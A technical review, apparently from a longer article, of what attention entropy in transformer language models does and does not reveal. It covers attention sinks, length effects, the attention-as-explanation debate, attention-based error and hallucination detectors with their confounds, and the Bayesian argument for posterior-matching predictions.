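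Most models have hundreds of heads, and the measured entropy depends on whether one averages their weights or their entropies. Suppose one head has weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and a second has 0.01, 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01. Each has an entropy of 0.24 bits. Their average weights are 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, with an entropy of 1.14 bits, so two sharp heads look like one diffuse head. The entropy of the average weights is never lower than the average of the heads' entropies, and the difference measures how much the heads differ in where they attend. To avoid this bias, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) computes the entropy of each head before averaging. Li and colleagues average the weights first, so some of the spread they measure may be specialisation among heads.

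### Sharp attention with an uncertain output, and the reverse

A toy model with a single head is enough to separate attention entropy from output entropy. The model chooses between answers A and B. Each token's value is one number, $v_j$, the amount by which it favours A in logits, the scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The head averages the values, and the probability of A is

$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\sum_j a_j v_j\right)}.$$

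In the first case, the head puts a weight of 0.97 on one token and 0.01 on each of three others. All four tokens have a value of 0, which favours neither answer, so the average is 0 and the output is 50/50. The attention entropy is 0.24 bits, close to its minimum of 0, while the output entropy is at its maximum of 1 bit.

In the second case, the head spreads its attention equally over four tokens, each of which favours A by 6 logits. Attention entropy is at its maximum of 2 bits. The average value is 6, so the model gives A a probability of 99.8%. Exchanging the values produces the other two combinations:

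| Attention weights | Values | Attention entropy | Probability of A | Output entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.24 bits | 50% | 1 bit |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 2 bits | 99.8% | 0.02 bits |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 0.24 bits | 99.8% | 0.02 bits |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 6, 6, −6, −6 | 2 bits | 50% | 1 bit |

Attention entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention across positions. It doesn't determine output entropy, because the output also depends on the information at those positions. In the table, an attention entropy of 0.24 bits occurs with two different output entropies. In a full model, the output also depends on the other heads, the feed-forward layers and the existing contents of the residual stream.

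Both mismatches occur in real models. In the reasoning traces that Li and colleagues studied, words such as "Maybe", "Wait" and "First" tended to combine sharp attention, focused on few earlier tokens, with an uncertain next-token prediction. Words such as "divide" and "minus" tended to be predictable while attention was diffuse. In one trace the model wrote "x-2=e", and the wrong token "e" had unusually high output entropy. Such peaks in output entropy did not generally coincide with peaks in attention entropy.

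### Scale, length and position

Attention entropy can change without any change in the evidence, for example when the query and key vectors change in length. If one token scores 1 higher than three others that are tied, it gets a weight of 0.48 and the entropy is 1.83 bits. Doubling the length of every query and key multiplies the scores by four, which widens the gap to 4. The top token's weight rises to 0.95 and the entropy falls to 0.38 bits, although the ranking of the tokens is the same.

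*Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gap between a head's lowest and highest scores cannot exceed a bound that grows with the size of the query and key matrices and the length of the vectors they multiply. A head therefore needs large weights or large inputs to become sharp. *SSA* (2025), a paper on how models learn from examples in the prompt, describes how large inputs can make attention collapse onto a single token, whether or not that token is relevant.

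Length has the opposite effect. Suppose all of a head's scores lie between $m$ and $M$. The numerator of any attention weight is then at most $e^M$, and the denominator, a sum over $n$ tokens, is at least $n e^m$. Hence

$$a_j \le \frac{e^{M-m}}{n}.$$

If the spread $M-m$ stays below a fixed limit, every weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows. Veličković and colleagues prove that such a limit exists in any trained transformer with a finite vocabulary, so every head that attends to the whole text must eventually become diffuse.

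On a file of about 4,000 tokens of program code, the spread averaged 5.69 across the heads of Google's Gemma 2B and ranged from 2.28 to 14.78. The table shows what happens to a head with the average spread if one relevant token has the highest score and all the others have the lowest.

| Tokens in the text | Weight on the relevant token | Attention entropy | Effective number | Normalised entropy |
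|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.47 bits | 1.4 | 0.12 |
| 256 | 0.54 | 4.70 bits | 26 | 0.59 |
| 4,096 | 0.07 | 11.55 bits | 2,992 | 0.96 |

The relevant token has the same advantage in every row. Dividing by $\log n$ corrects for the higher maximum entropy but not for the dilution, so the effect remains. A head with a spread of 14.78 could still put more than 99% of its weight on one token at 4,096 tokens, so the length at which attention stops being sharp differs greatly between heads.

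Veličković and colleagues also observed this dilution in practice. They trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size but spread out as they doubled the number of items. In Gemma 2B, entropy in the first layer rose when they asked for the maximum of a longer list. Forcing the heads to be sharp by giving all the weight to the highest score can lower accuracy, because the highest score sometimes belongs to the wrong item.

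The maximum attention entropy also depends on a token's position. In most language models a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first token always has an entropy of zero, the second can reach 1 bit and the thousandth almost 10. Some models also restrict certain heads to a window of recent tokens, which limits their entropy to the logarithm of the window's size. Comparing entropy between a short answer and a long one, or between the start and end of an answer, therefore mixes changes in what the model attends to with changes in the number of tokens available.

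### Attention sinks

The largest distortion comes from attention sinks, tokens that receive much attention although they contribute little content. The usual sink is the first token, often a marker that opens every text. In a typical prompt to Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of all attention goes to this marker, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*

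A sink makes attention look sharp. If it has a share $s$ of a head's attention, the entropy splits into two parts:

$$H = h(s) + (1-s)\,H_{\text{rest}},$$

where $h(s)$ is the entropy of the division between the sink and everything else, and $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy among the other tokens after rescaling their weights to sum to one. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found an average share of 0.708 for the first token in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. At that share, a head that switches from one other token to eight equally weighted ones gains only 0.88 bits instead of 3. Conversely, if the sink's share rises from 0.708 to 0.95 while those eight tokens stay equally weighted, the entropy falls by 1.3 bits. Nothing has changed in how the head divides its attention among the tokens with content.

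In the same Llama model, the average attention entropy was 1.21 with the first token included and 2.61 without it. The first token contributed 14.2% of the attention layers' output, a fifth of its share of the attention weight.

When a head attends mainly to a sink, its attention can be sharp even though it gathers little evidence. Suppose that in the toy model a sink has a value of 0 and one other token favours A by 6 logits. With equal weights on the two, the attention entropy is 1 bit and the probability of A is 95%. If the sink's weight grows to 0.97, the attention entropy falls to 0.19 bits and the probability of A falls to 54%.

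Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that behaves much like this. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise it attends to the opening marker, whose value vector is the shortest, so the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Attention entropy is low in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

Leaving out the first token and rescaling the remaining attention weights may not remove every sink, because other tokens can be sinks too. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) examined 11 model families and found weaker sinks that arise in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers. The layer where the main sink forms can also vary between prompts. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) found that a Qwen3 model formed its sink at layer 3 for 10 of 50 prompts and at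 layer 7 for the other 40. Attention entropy at layer 5 could differ between these two groups just because the sink has formed in one and not yet in the other.

A sink also has some effect on the model's output. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token's value vector tends to point away from those of the other tokens, so it partly cancels what they add. They also found that gradually shrinking this vector to zero made the model's predictions steadily worse. Entropy calculated without the sink better describes how attention is spread over content, but it doesn't account for the sink's effect on the output.

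### Why sinks form

According to the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a widely discussed explanation for attention sinks starts from the fact that softmax weights must sum to one. A head has to put its attention somewhere even when no token is relevant, and attending to a token with a small value vector has little effect on the head's output. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* by replacing softmax with a sigmoid function, which weights each token independently. No sinks appeared in models of up to one billion parameters.

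Gu and colleagues also found that sinks hardly depend on the meaning of the text. On ordinary text, 99% of heads in Llama 3 8B gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. On random tokens, 91% did. When the text was one token repeated, none did, because every position, including the first, then had the same hidden state.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that some tasks require a sink. In the task studied, a model must output the average of the preceding tokens at a trigger token, and zero everywhere else. If a one-layer softmax model puts appreciable weight on ordinary tokens where its output should be zero, it can keep the output near zero only by mapping those tokens to values near zero. Those values then contain too little information to calculate the average when the trigger arrives. The model must therefore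 put nearly all its attention on the opening marker until the trigger appears. With several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position. Attention based on the ReLU function, whose weights need not sum to one, solves the task without a sink.

Barbero and colleagues give a different but compatible explanation. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and in a deep model with a long context, too much mixing would make the hidden states hard to tell apart. Sinks slow this mixing. When the researchers changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through the hidden states if they had removed the opening marker.

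They argue that training on longer contexts should therefore strengthen sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, report results that are hard to reconcile with this. They trained versions of a seven-billion-parameter model, and 46.0% of heads in the standard version had a sink. Raising the maximum context from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens did not change this share as long as training also covered positions with little context. When they trained the model only on predictions at positions beyond roughly the first 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, the share fell to between 1.2% and 13.0%. They conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby text is enough.

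In another version, gates scaled the attention output up or down depending on the current hidden state. The share of heads with a sink dropped to 4.5%, and the model predicted text as well as before. Gates that did not depend on the input left the share at 42.2%. This supports the view that a sink is a way to switch a head off, which becomes unnecessary when a gate can do it.

Attention sinks form differently in different models. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) finds that in Llama 2 7B the sink appears at the layer where the norm of the first token's hidden state suddenly becomes very large, and considers this extreme norm a critical precursor. But when Sun and colleagues largely suppressed such extreme values by changing the normalisation, between 42% and 61% of heads still had a sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) concludes that no single mechanism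 explains sinks in every model, since they also appear in models that lack one or another part of GPT-2's circuit.

Yang and Song compared prompts at the same layer of the same model and found that the way hidden states vary across tokens changes about two to three layers before a sink forms. When they predicted whether a sink would appear at the next layer, using this variation along with the current attention pattern raised average precision, a measure of ranking quality, from 0.857 to 0.913. When they altered the variation directly, later sinks became weaker in two models and stronger in a third.

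These findings make it risky to compare attention entropy between models. In experiments by Sun and colleagues, increasing head size from 8 to 128 dimensions raised the share of heads with a sink from 4.1% to 46.0%, and changing only the learning rate moved it between 18.6% and 51.5%. One model can have sharper attention than another because of how its developers built or trained it.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

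Researchers argued about what attention weights reveal before large language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied recurrent networks with an attention layer, on tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. The weights often correlated only weakly with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changed when the word was removed. Jain and Wallace also searched, one text at a time, for very different weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found some.

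Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this second result proves less than it seems to, because no trained model had produced the alternative weights. They trained complete models to make similar predictions with different attention, then gave the original and alternative attention weights to a simpler network as a fixed guide. The original weights helped that network more, which suggests those weights had captured something about the task. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on whether an explanation has to describe the model's actual reasoning or only offer a plausible account of its output.

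*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner et al., 2019) shows that different attention weights can give exactly the same output. For example, if three tokens have values of 6, 0 and −6, the head's output is 0 whether all the weight is on the middle token, the outer two have half each, or all three have a third. The attention entropy in these cases is 0, 1 and 1.58 bits respectively, but no later layer could detect the difference from this head's output.

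This freedom is large in longer texts. If value vectors have $d$ coordinates and the text has $n$ tokens, the weights can vary in at least $n-d-1$ independent directions without changing their sum or the head's output. With 4,000 tokens and 128 coordinates, that is 3,871 directions. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in any of these directions gives another valid set of weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies here, since the model's queries and keys may be unable to produce the alternatives. But attention entropy can still vary without changing the head's output.

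Later work has mostly tried to include the values instead of settling whether attention "is" explanation. Some measures multiply each weight by the length of the token's value vector. Cunningham and Muça Cirone also take its direction into account. If $o$ is the output, they define the contribution of token $j$ as

$$c_j = a_j \,\frac{\lVert v_j\rVert}{\lVert o\rVert}\,\cos(v_j, o).$$

The contributions sum to one, but a token that works against the output has a negative contribution. To test the measure, the researchers removed the tokens it ranked highest or lowest and recorded how much worse the model's predictions became. In four models with seven to eight billion parameters, contributions identified important tokens better than raw attention weights, which did worst of the four measures tested. Among tokens other than the first, attention weights alone accounted for 45% of the variation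 in contributions, and attention and direction together accounted for 83%. At the first token, attention weights alone accounted for 8%. The 45% is, if anything, surprisingly low, since attention is itself a factor in the formula.

Token contributions still describe the output of an attention layer, not the model's answer. One token can account for most of what a layer adds to the hidden state even if that addition does not favour any one answer.

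### From routing to confidence

A rise in attention entropy is evidence about routing, or where a head takes information from. If the number of visible tokens and the sink's share have stayed the same, the head is now drawing on more tokens. Whether the model has also become less confident depends on what those tokens contribute and what the head does.

When a head chooses between rival candidates, diffuse attention does mean an uncertain output, as is usually assumed. Suppose one token favours A by 6 logits and another favours B by 6. If the head gives them weights of 0.97 and 0.03, the toy model assigns A a probability of 99.6%. With equal weights, that probability falls to 50%.

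When a head pools evidence, its attention entropy can rise as its estimate becomes more certain. This happens in the head that computes an exact posterior with the help of a start token. If all measurements have a precision of 1, the start token and the $n$ measurements each get a weight of $1/(n+1)$. The attention entropy is then $\log_2(n+1)$ bits, and the posterior variance is $1/(n+1)$. Going from one measurement to nine raises the entropy from 1 bit to 3.3 bits and lowers the variance from 0.5 to 0.1.

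Differences in routing can still matter even where they don't directly measure confidence. Li and colleagues trained a model to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, but updated it only on selected tokens. Training was stable when they used the fifth of tokens with the sharpest attention, but collapsed in five of eight runs when they used the fifth with the most diffuse attention. Selecting tokens by output entropy did not reproduce this pattern, so attention entropy captured a difference between tokens that output entropy did not.

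Averaging attention entropy over a whole model combines heads of both kinds. It also combines layers, and attention sharpens with depth by about 86% in some architectures and about 5% in another, according to Agarwal and colleagues. When Ostmeier and colleagues use attention entropy to predict whether answers are correct, they keep the heads separate and fit a coefficient for each. The coefficient can be positive for one head and negative for another, but fitting it requires answers already marked right or wrong.

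## How well attention patterns predict wrong answers

Attention entropy can help predict wrong answers even though it does not measure confidence directly. The best results come from classifiers that treat each attention head separately, such as Ostmeier and colleagues' Head Entropy. They tested it on five models from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The datasets included TriviaQA, where models answer trivia questions from memory, HotpotQA, where they combine facts from supplied passages, and MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions.

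For each answer, the method averages each head's entropy over the answer's tokens. A logistic regression then converts a weighted sum of these averages into a probability that the answer is correct. Ostmeier and colleagues fitted the regression on 50,000 marked answers per dataset, with a penalty that sets many of its coefficients to zero.

When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, Head Entropy's AUROC averaged 0.88. Lookback Lens, a classifier based on how each head divides its attention between the prompt and the answer so far, reached 0.86. Ostmeier and colleagues report an advantage of 0.07 to 0.21 over measures that need no training, such as the average probability of the answer's tokens. The advantage was smaller on MedMCQA with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, where Head Entropy scored 0.72 and average token probability 0.68.

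The attention entropies over the question alone, before the model had written anything, still gave an average AUROC of 0.74. A classifier could reach that score by learning which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, so the result doesn't show that the model represents its own uncertainty.

The theory behind the method is weaker than its results. Ostmeier and colleagues argue that training changes high-entropy attention patterns most, leaving patterns that are sharp and well learned. They base this on the size of softmax's derivative (its Schatten-2 norm), which they say rises with entropy. But the norm can also fall as entropy rises. It is 0 when one token has all the weight, 0.5 when two tokens share it equally, and 0.1 when a hundred do. They also acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why high entropy counts towards a correct answer in some heads and against it in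 others.

### Divergence from uniform attention

Van Dijk fits a similar classifier to a different-looking quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a head's attention weights and an equal spread over all $n$ visible tokens. Because the weights sum to one, this divergence is

$$\sum_j a_j \log\frac{a_j}{1/n} = \log n + \sum_j a_j \log a_j = \log n - H.$$

At a fixed length, then, the divergence falls by as much as attention entropy rises. The $\log n$ term adjusts for length so that an equal spread scores 0 in any text. The divergence still depends somewhat on length, as does entropy divided by $\log n$. For example, a head that always attends equally to four tokens has a divergence of 2 bits in a text of 16 tokens and 10 bits in a text of 4,096.

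The adjustment also gives the classifier access to the length of the text. If $\beta_h$ is the coefficient for head $h$, the classifier's sum is

$$\sum_h \beta_h(\log n - H_h) = \log n \sum_h \beta_h - \sum_h \beta_h H_h.$$

The last term is a classifier on entropies with the signs reversed. The term before it depends only on length and disappears only if the coefficients add up to zero. Averaging over the answer's tokens, as van Dijk does, replaces $\log n$ with its average but changes nothing else.

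Van Dijk tested three models on four datasets, with these AUROCs:

| Dataset | Task | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 4B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Multiple choice about common misconceptions | 0.906 | 0.906 | 0.891 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia from memory | 0.835 | 0.846 | 0.835 |
| HotpotQA | Facts from supplied passages | 0.804 | 0.796 | 0.778 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 0.767 | 0.945 | 0.789 |

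The TruthfulQA results used only 272 questions per run, far fewer than the models have attention heads. On HotpotQA with Mistral, the method did better than semantic entropy, which compares the meanings of several sampled answers (0.70), and perplexity, which uses only token probabilities (0.55). On TriviaQA, a probe on hidden states did slightly better than attention (0.850 against 0.835). Van Dijk took all these comparison figures from other papers instead of running the methods on the same answers.

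Van Dijk also found that extremely concentrated attention was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. If spread-out attention indicated errors, we would expect the opposite.

### Attention to the preceding token

In *Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) look at a single attention weight instead of the whole distribution. They asked Llama 3.1 8B what King Henry is holding in a portrait of Henry VII. One head in layer 29 attended strongly to the preceding token throughout the answer, except at the false word "falcon", where this weight dropped sharply. We can't tell from the drop alone whether attention became more diffuse or moved to another token.

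Their method, RAUQ, needs no marked answers. In each layer it selects the head with the highest average attention to the preceding token. It then calculates a confidence $c_i$ for each token of the answer from the token's probability $P_i$, the selected head's weight $a_i$ on the preceding token, and the confidence in that preceding token:

$$c_1 = P_1, \qquad c_i = \alpha P_i + (1-\alpha)\,a_i\,c_{i-1}.$$

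The constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between probability and attention, and is 0.2 for question answering and translation. Suppose every token has a probability of 0.9 and every attention weight is 0.8. The confidences of the first four tokens are then 0.90, 0.76, 0.66 and 0.60. If the attention weight drops to 0.1 at the third token, that token's confidence falls to 0.24, and the fourth token's falls to 0.33 although its own probability and attention weight are unchanged. Low confidence in one token therefore lowers the confidence of the tokens that build on it. A layer's uncertainty score is the average of $-\log c_i$ over the answer, and RAUQ reports the highest score among the middle layers.

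Vazhentsev and colleagues compared RAUQ with 15 other methods on four models and 12 datasets. Their main measure is the prediction rejection ratio, which shows how much average quality improves from discarding the most doubtful outputs. It is 0 for random discarding and 1 for perfect discarding. RAUQ averaged 0.414, and the next best method, the probability of the whole output, averaged 0.307.

Most of this advantage came from summarisation and translation. On question answering, RAUQ's AUROC was only 0.005 to 0.013 higher than that of plain output probability, depending on the model.

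The summarisation results may partly reflect length. For summarisation, Vazhentsev and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0, so each token's confidence is the previous token's confidence multiplied by an attention weight. If every weight is 0.8 and the first token is certain, a summary of 11 tokens gets an uncertainty score of 1.1, and one of 101 tokens gets 11.2. The longer summary scores as more uncertain even though the attention weights are the same. Removing the recurrence, which causes this growth, lowered Llama's rejection ratios on the three summarisation datasets from 0.566, 0.269 and 0.290 to 0.226, 0.161 and 0.126. This fits with length explaining part of the gain, but Vazhentsev and colleagues did not test that explanation.

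### Attention over images

In models that describe images, raw attention entropy can also be high when a head attends to only one object. Each image token covers a small patch, so a head that attends evenly to a dog covering 100 patches has an entropy of 6.6 bits. To correct for this, *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* uses a separate vision model to label the image regions, adds up the attention within each class of object, computes the entropy over classes, and divides by the logarithm of the number of classes. All the attention on the dog then counts toward one class, so the entropy is 0.

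To detect hallucinated objects, meaning objects that the model mentions but the image does not contain, the paper combines this entropy $E$ with $M$, the share of a head's attention that goes to the image at all:

$$R = M(1-E).$$

The score averages $R$ over all heads in the middle layers. On captions for 1,000 photographs, it distinguished real from hallucinated objects with an AUROC of 0.766 for LLaVA-1.5 7B and 0.757 for the 13B version. The best competing method, which also uses attention in the middle layers, reached 0.749 and 0.747.

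The paper reports no detection result for $M$ or $E$ alone, so how much the entropy adds is unclear. Position in the caption could also contribute. When the researchers raised the maximum caption length from 64 to 128 tokens, the share of mentioned objects that were hallucinated rose from 6.6% to 13.3%, so objects mentioned later are more often hallucinated. Attention to the image may also decline as the caption grows, because there is more text to attend to.

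The researchers also used the entropy to redirect attention while the model was writing captions. The share of captions with a hallucinated object fell from 47.9% to 24.2%, but the share of real objects mentioned also fell, from 78.1% to 68.2%.

### Results on other datasets

A detector is most useful if it works on questions unlike those used to build it. When Ostmeier and colleagues trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on the other two, Head Entropy's average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.76, with 0.68 for both Llama models and about 0.80 for the three Qwen models. Lookback Lens's average fell further, to 0.70.

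Part of the drop may come from a difference in the scale of the entropies. The average prompt has about 26 tokens in TriviaQA and 1,243 in HotpotQA, which limits entropy at the end of the prompt to about 4.7 and 10.3 bits respectively. Coefficients fitted to raw entropies from one dataset may not suit the other.

Vazhentsev and colleagues found a steeper decline when they trained detectors on all but one dataset and tested them on the remaining one. Lookback Lens's average rejection ratio fell from 0.519 to 0.114, and another trained attention-based method's fell from 0.518 to 0.146. RAUQ avoids this decline because it has no coefficients to fit. It scored 0.420 on the same datasets, worse than both methods on familiar data but much better on unfamiliar data.

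Untrained attention entropy can also work on one dataset and fail on another. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) tested three models with weights compressed to four bits each. The true and false answers came from the test sets, not from the models. Aiersilan measured attention entropy at the last token of each answer, averaged over heads. The table gives its AUROC at the best of three layers (first, middle and last) and the AUROC range for linear probes trained on hidden states.

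| Test set | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval-QA | 0.941 | 0.902 | 0.866 | 0.997–0.998 |
| FEVER | 0.686 | 0.580 | 0.609 | 0.921–0.960 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.603 | 0.581 | 0.489 | 0.904–0.915 |
| Synthetic facts | 0.639 | 0.774 | 0.683 | 0.998–1.000 |

The probes did much better, but Aiersilan trained and tested each probe on a single dataset. The near-perfect scores on synthetic facts are particularly weak evidence. The 400 statements come from only 78 facts, such as the capital of France, so the same facts almost certainly appear in both the training and test data.

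Of the four sets, only HaluEval-QA supplies a passage containing the evidence. Aiersilan suggests that attention concentrates on the relevant words when the passage supports the answer. That explanation is doubtful because the best layer on this set was the first. In that layer, the last answer token's query depends only on the token and its position, because the token has not yet received any information from the passage. A head could concentrate on the same word elsewhere in the text, but it could not yet determine whether the passage supports the answer.

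Differences in the form of the answers could also explain the HaluEval result. The true and false answers to a question share the same passage, so any difference in entropy must come from the answers themselves. They may differ in length, which Aiersilan does not control for. On other question-answering datasets, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that simple measures of answer length could do about as well as complex detection methods. A long answer is also more likely to be a full sentence, so its last token may be a full stop instead of a name, and attention from a full stop can look quite different. These cues are mostly absent from the synthetic set, where true and false statements differ in a single word, and entropy did much worse there. Matching the HaluEval answers for length and final token would show how much the scores of 0.866 to 0.941 depend on these cues.

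### Why training on separate heads helps

A trained classifier can use attention heads whose entropies change in opposite directions when an answer is wrong, while averaging the heads cancels those changes out. Suppose one head pools evidence and has an entropy of 3 bits when the answer is right and 1 bit when it is wrong. A second head chooses between rival candidates and has an entropy of 1 bit for right answers and 3 bits for wrong ones. The average is 2 bits in both cases, so its AUROC is 0.5. A classifier that subtracts the second entropy from the first gets +2 for right answers and −2 for wrong ones, so it separates them perfectly.

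The opposite effects of different heads in Head Entropy fit this account. Vazhentsev and colleagues also found that, in the selected head, the attention weight on the preceding token differed clearly between right and wrong answers. The difference vanished when they averaged over all heads in the layer.

The same flexibility makes transfer difficult, since a head that pools evidence in one task may do something else in another. In van Dijk's experiments, no single head was selected on all four datasets. This is only weak evidence of specialisation, because many heads provide overlapping information, and small differences in the data can change which ones a classifier selects. When van Dijk removed the 50 most influential heads and refitted the classifier on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose slightly, from 0.858 to 0.872.

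### Finding an answer and recalling one

Attention may predict wrong answers better when the answer is in the prompt. If a model has to find a date in a passage, for example, a head that doesn't attend mainly to the right sentence may cause an error. But when the model has to recall the capital of Australia, a head can attend sharply to "Australia" whether or not later layers associate the name with Canberra.

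In *InternalInspector I2*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2024) found such a difference in Llama 2 7B. They trained classifiers to judge whether an answer was correct, using the output vectors of either the attention layers or the feed-forward layers at the last token of the prompt. The classifiers did not use the attention weights.

| Dataset | Source of the answer | Accuracy from attention outputs | Accuracy from feed-forward outputs |
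|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Memory | 50.4% | 70.3% |
| MMLU | Memory | 53.5% | 71.7% |
| SQuAD | Reading | 72.8% | 61.5% |
| OpenBookQA | Reading | 70.7% | 57.7% |

The studies of attention weights do not show the same division. With Llama 3.1 8B, Head Entropy reached an AUROC of 0.94 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on HotpotQA, so it did better on recall than on reading. Van Dijk's results are also better on TriviaQA, by 0.03 to 0.06. These classifiers use attention during the answer, whereas Beigi and colleagues use attention only up to the end of the prompt. Attention during the answer can reflect the answer's length and wording as well as the search for information. Attention entropy may therefore be easier to interpret when context is supplied, but it can predict errors without that context.

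### Controls for length, output confidence and dataset

Length is the most obvious alternative explanation for these results, because it affects attention entropy and often predicts errors by itself. In a set of paired answers to financial questions, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843. Adding confidence, question type and another feature of the test cases raised this only to 0.858.

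One way to control for length is to compare only answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) divides outputs into four groups by length and reports that its detector still reached 0.955 in the longest group. Another way is to measure how strongly a score correlates with length after controlling for correctness. *The First Token Knows* (2026) does this for a confidence score based on an answer's first token. With Llama, controlling for correctness weakened the score's correlation with length from −0.16 to −0.02 on one dataset, but only from −0.23 to −0.18 on TriviaQA.

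Van Dijk checked answer length as a separate predictor on TriviaQA with Llama and found an AUROC of 0.36, described in the paper as a weak reverse correlation. Shorter answers were more often correct, so predicting correctness from shortness gives an AUROC of 0.64. This is well below the 0.835 from attention, so length alone doesn't explain the result. However, the check doesn't show how much attention adds once length is known.

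The way researchers mark answers can also introduce an effect of length. Ostmeier and colleagues asked for answers of one to five words on HotpotQA and marked them mainly by exact match. The two Llama models wrote 48 tokens on average, and the smaller one was right only 17% of the time by this standard. Some of its "errors" may have been correct answers in the wrong format, which a classifier could learn to recognise. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the AUROC of perplexity for Mistral's answers to one set of questions was 0.852 when word overlap with a reference answer decided correctness, but 0.584 when a language model judged the meaning. In a check of 200 answers, the language model agreed with human markers far more often than word overlap did.

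A second control is for output confidence. If the next-token probabilities already identify the doubtful answers, attention has to improve on those probabilities to be useful. The third control is to test the detector on datasets that weren't used to fit it. The table shows which of these controls each study used.

| Study | Length | Output confidence | Unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostmeier and colleagues | Not controlled | Compared separately | Yes, with a drop from 0.88 to 0.76 |
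| Van Dijk | Tested as a separate predictor in one setting | Compared with figures from another paper | No |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues | Not controlled | Compared, and tested with attention removed | Yes, with no fitting to the test datasets |
| *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* | Not controlled in detection | Compared separately | Not for detection |
| Aiersilan | Not controlled | No | Four datasets for untrained entropy, but no transfer test for probes |
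| Beigi and colleagues | Not controlled | Compared separately | Yes, with accuracy down from 76–84% to 54–62% |

Comparing two scores separately shows which predicts wrong answers better, but not whether one adds information to the other. None of these studies reports the more informative test, which would fit a model on length and output confidence, add the attention features, and measure how much the predictions improve on a new dataset.

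In the nearest equivalent experiment, Vazhentsev and colleagues removed the attention weight from RAUQ and kept the token probabilities and the recurrence. With Llama 3.1 8B, the rejection ratio on science questions fell from 0.506 to 0.273, but the plain probability of the answer, without any recurrence, scored 0.459. On TriviaQA, removing attention lowered the ratio only from 0.522 to 0.514, and plain probability scored slightly higher than both, at 0.527.

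## Transformers compared with an exact posterior

A score can predict errors well even if the model's uncertainty is far too large or too small. Checking the size of that uncertainty requires knowing how uncertain the model should be, so researchers train small transformers on artificial data for which they can calculate the exact posterior. They have a theoretical reason to expect the models to match it.

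### Why training favours Bayesian predictions

Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two kinds of coin. One kind lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Someone draws a coin, flips it twice and gets two heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the coin is of the first kind is now 98.8%, so the probability of a third head is

$$0.988 \cdot 0.9 + 0.012 \cdot 0.1 \approx 0.89.$$

Statisticians call this weighted average over the hypotheses the posterior predictive.

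A model trained on many such sequences never observes which coin produced them. But 89% of the sequences that begin with two heads continue with a third, and training rewards the model for predicting exactly that. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is the average of $-\log q(y \mid c)$, where $q(y \mid c)$ is the probability the model gave to the token $y$ that followed the context $c$. If the true probabilities are $p(y \mid c)$, the expected loss after that context is

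$$-\sum_y p(y \mid c)\log q(y \mid c) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q).$$

The model cannot change the entropy $H(p)$. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when $q$ equals $p$ and positive otherwise, so the lowest possible loss requires $q = p$. If a hidden cause $\theta$, such as the kind of coin, generated the context, then

$$p(y \mid c) = \sum_\theta p(y \mid \theta, c)\,p(\theta \mid c),$$

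which is the posterior predictive.

The argument assumes unlimited data, a model large enough to represent the answer, and training that finds the optimum. It applies only to contexts like those in training. If the coins later come from a different bag, the model will still predict 89%. The argument also concerns only the model's output. A lookup table that returns 89% after two heads would give the same output without representing the coin.

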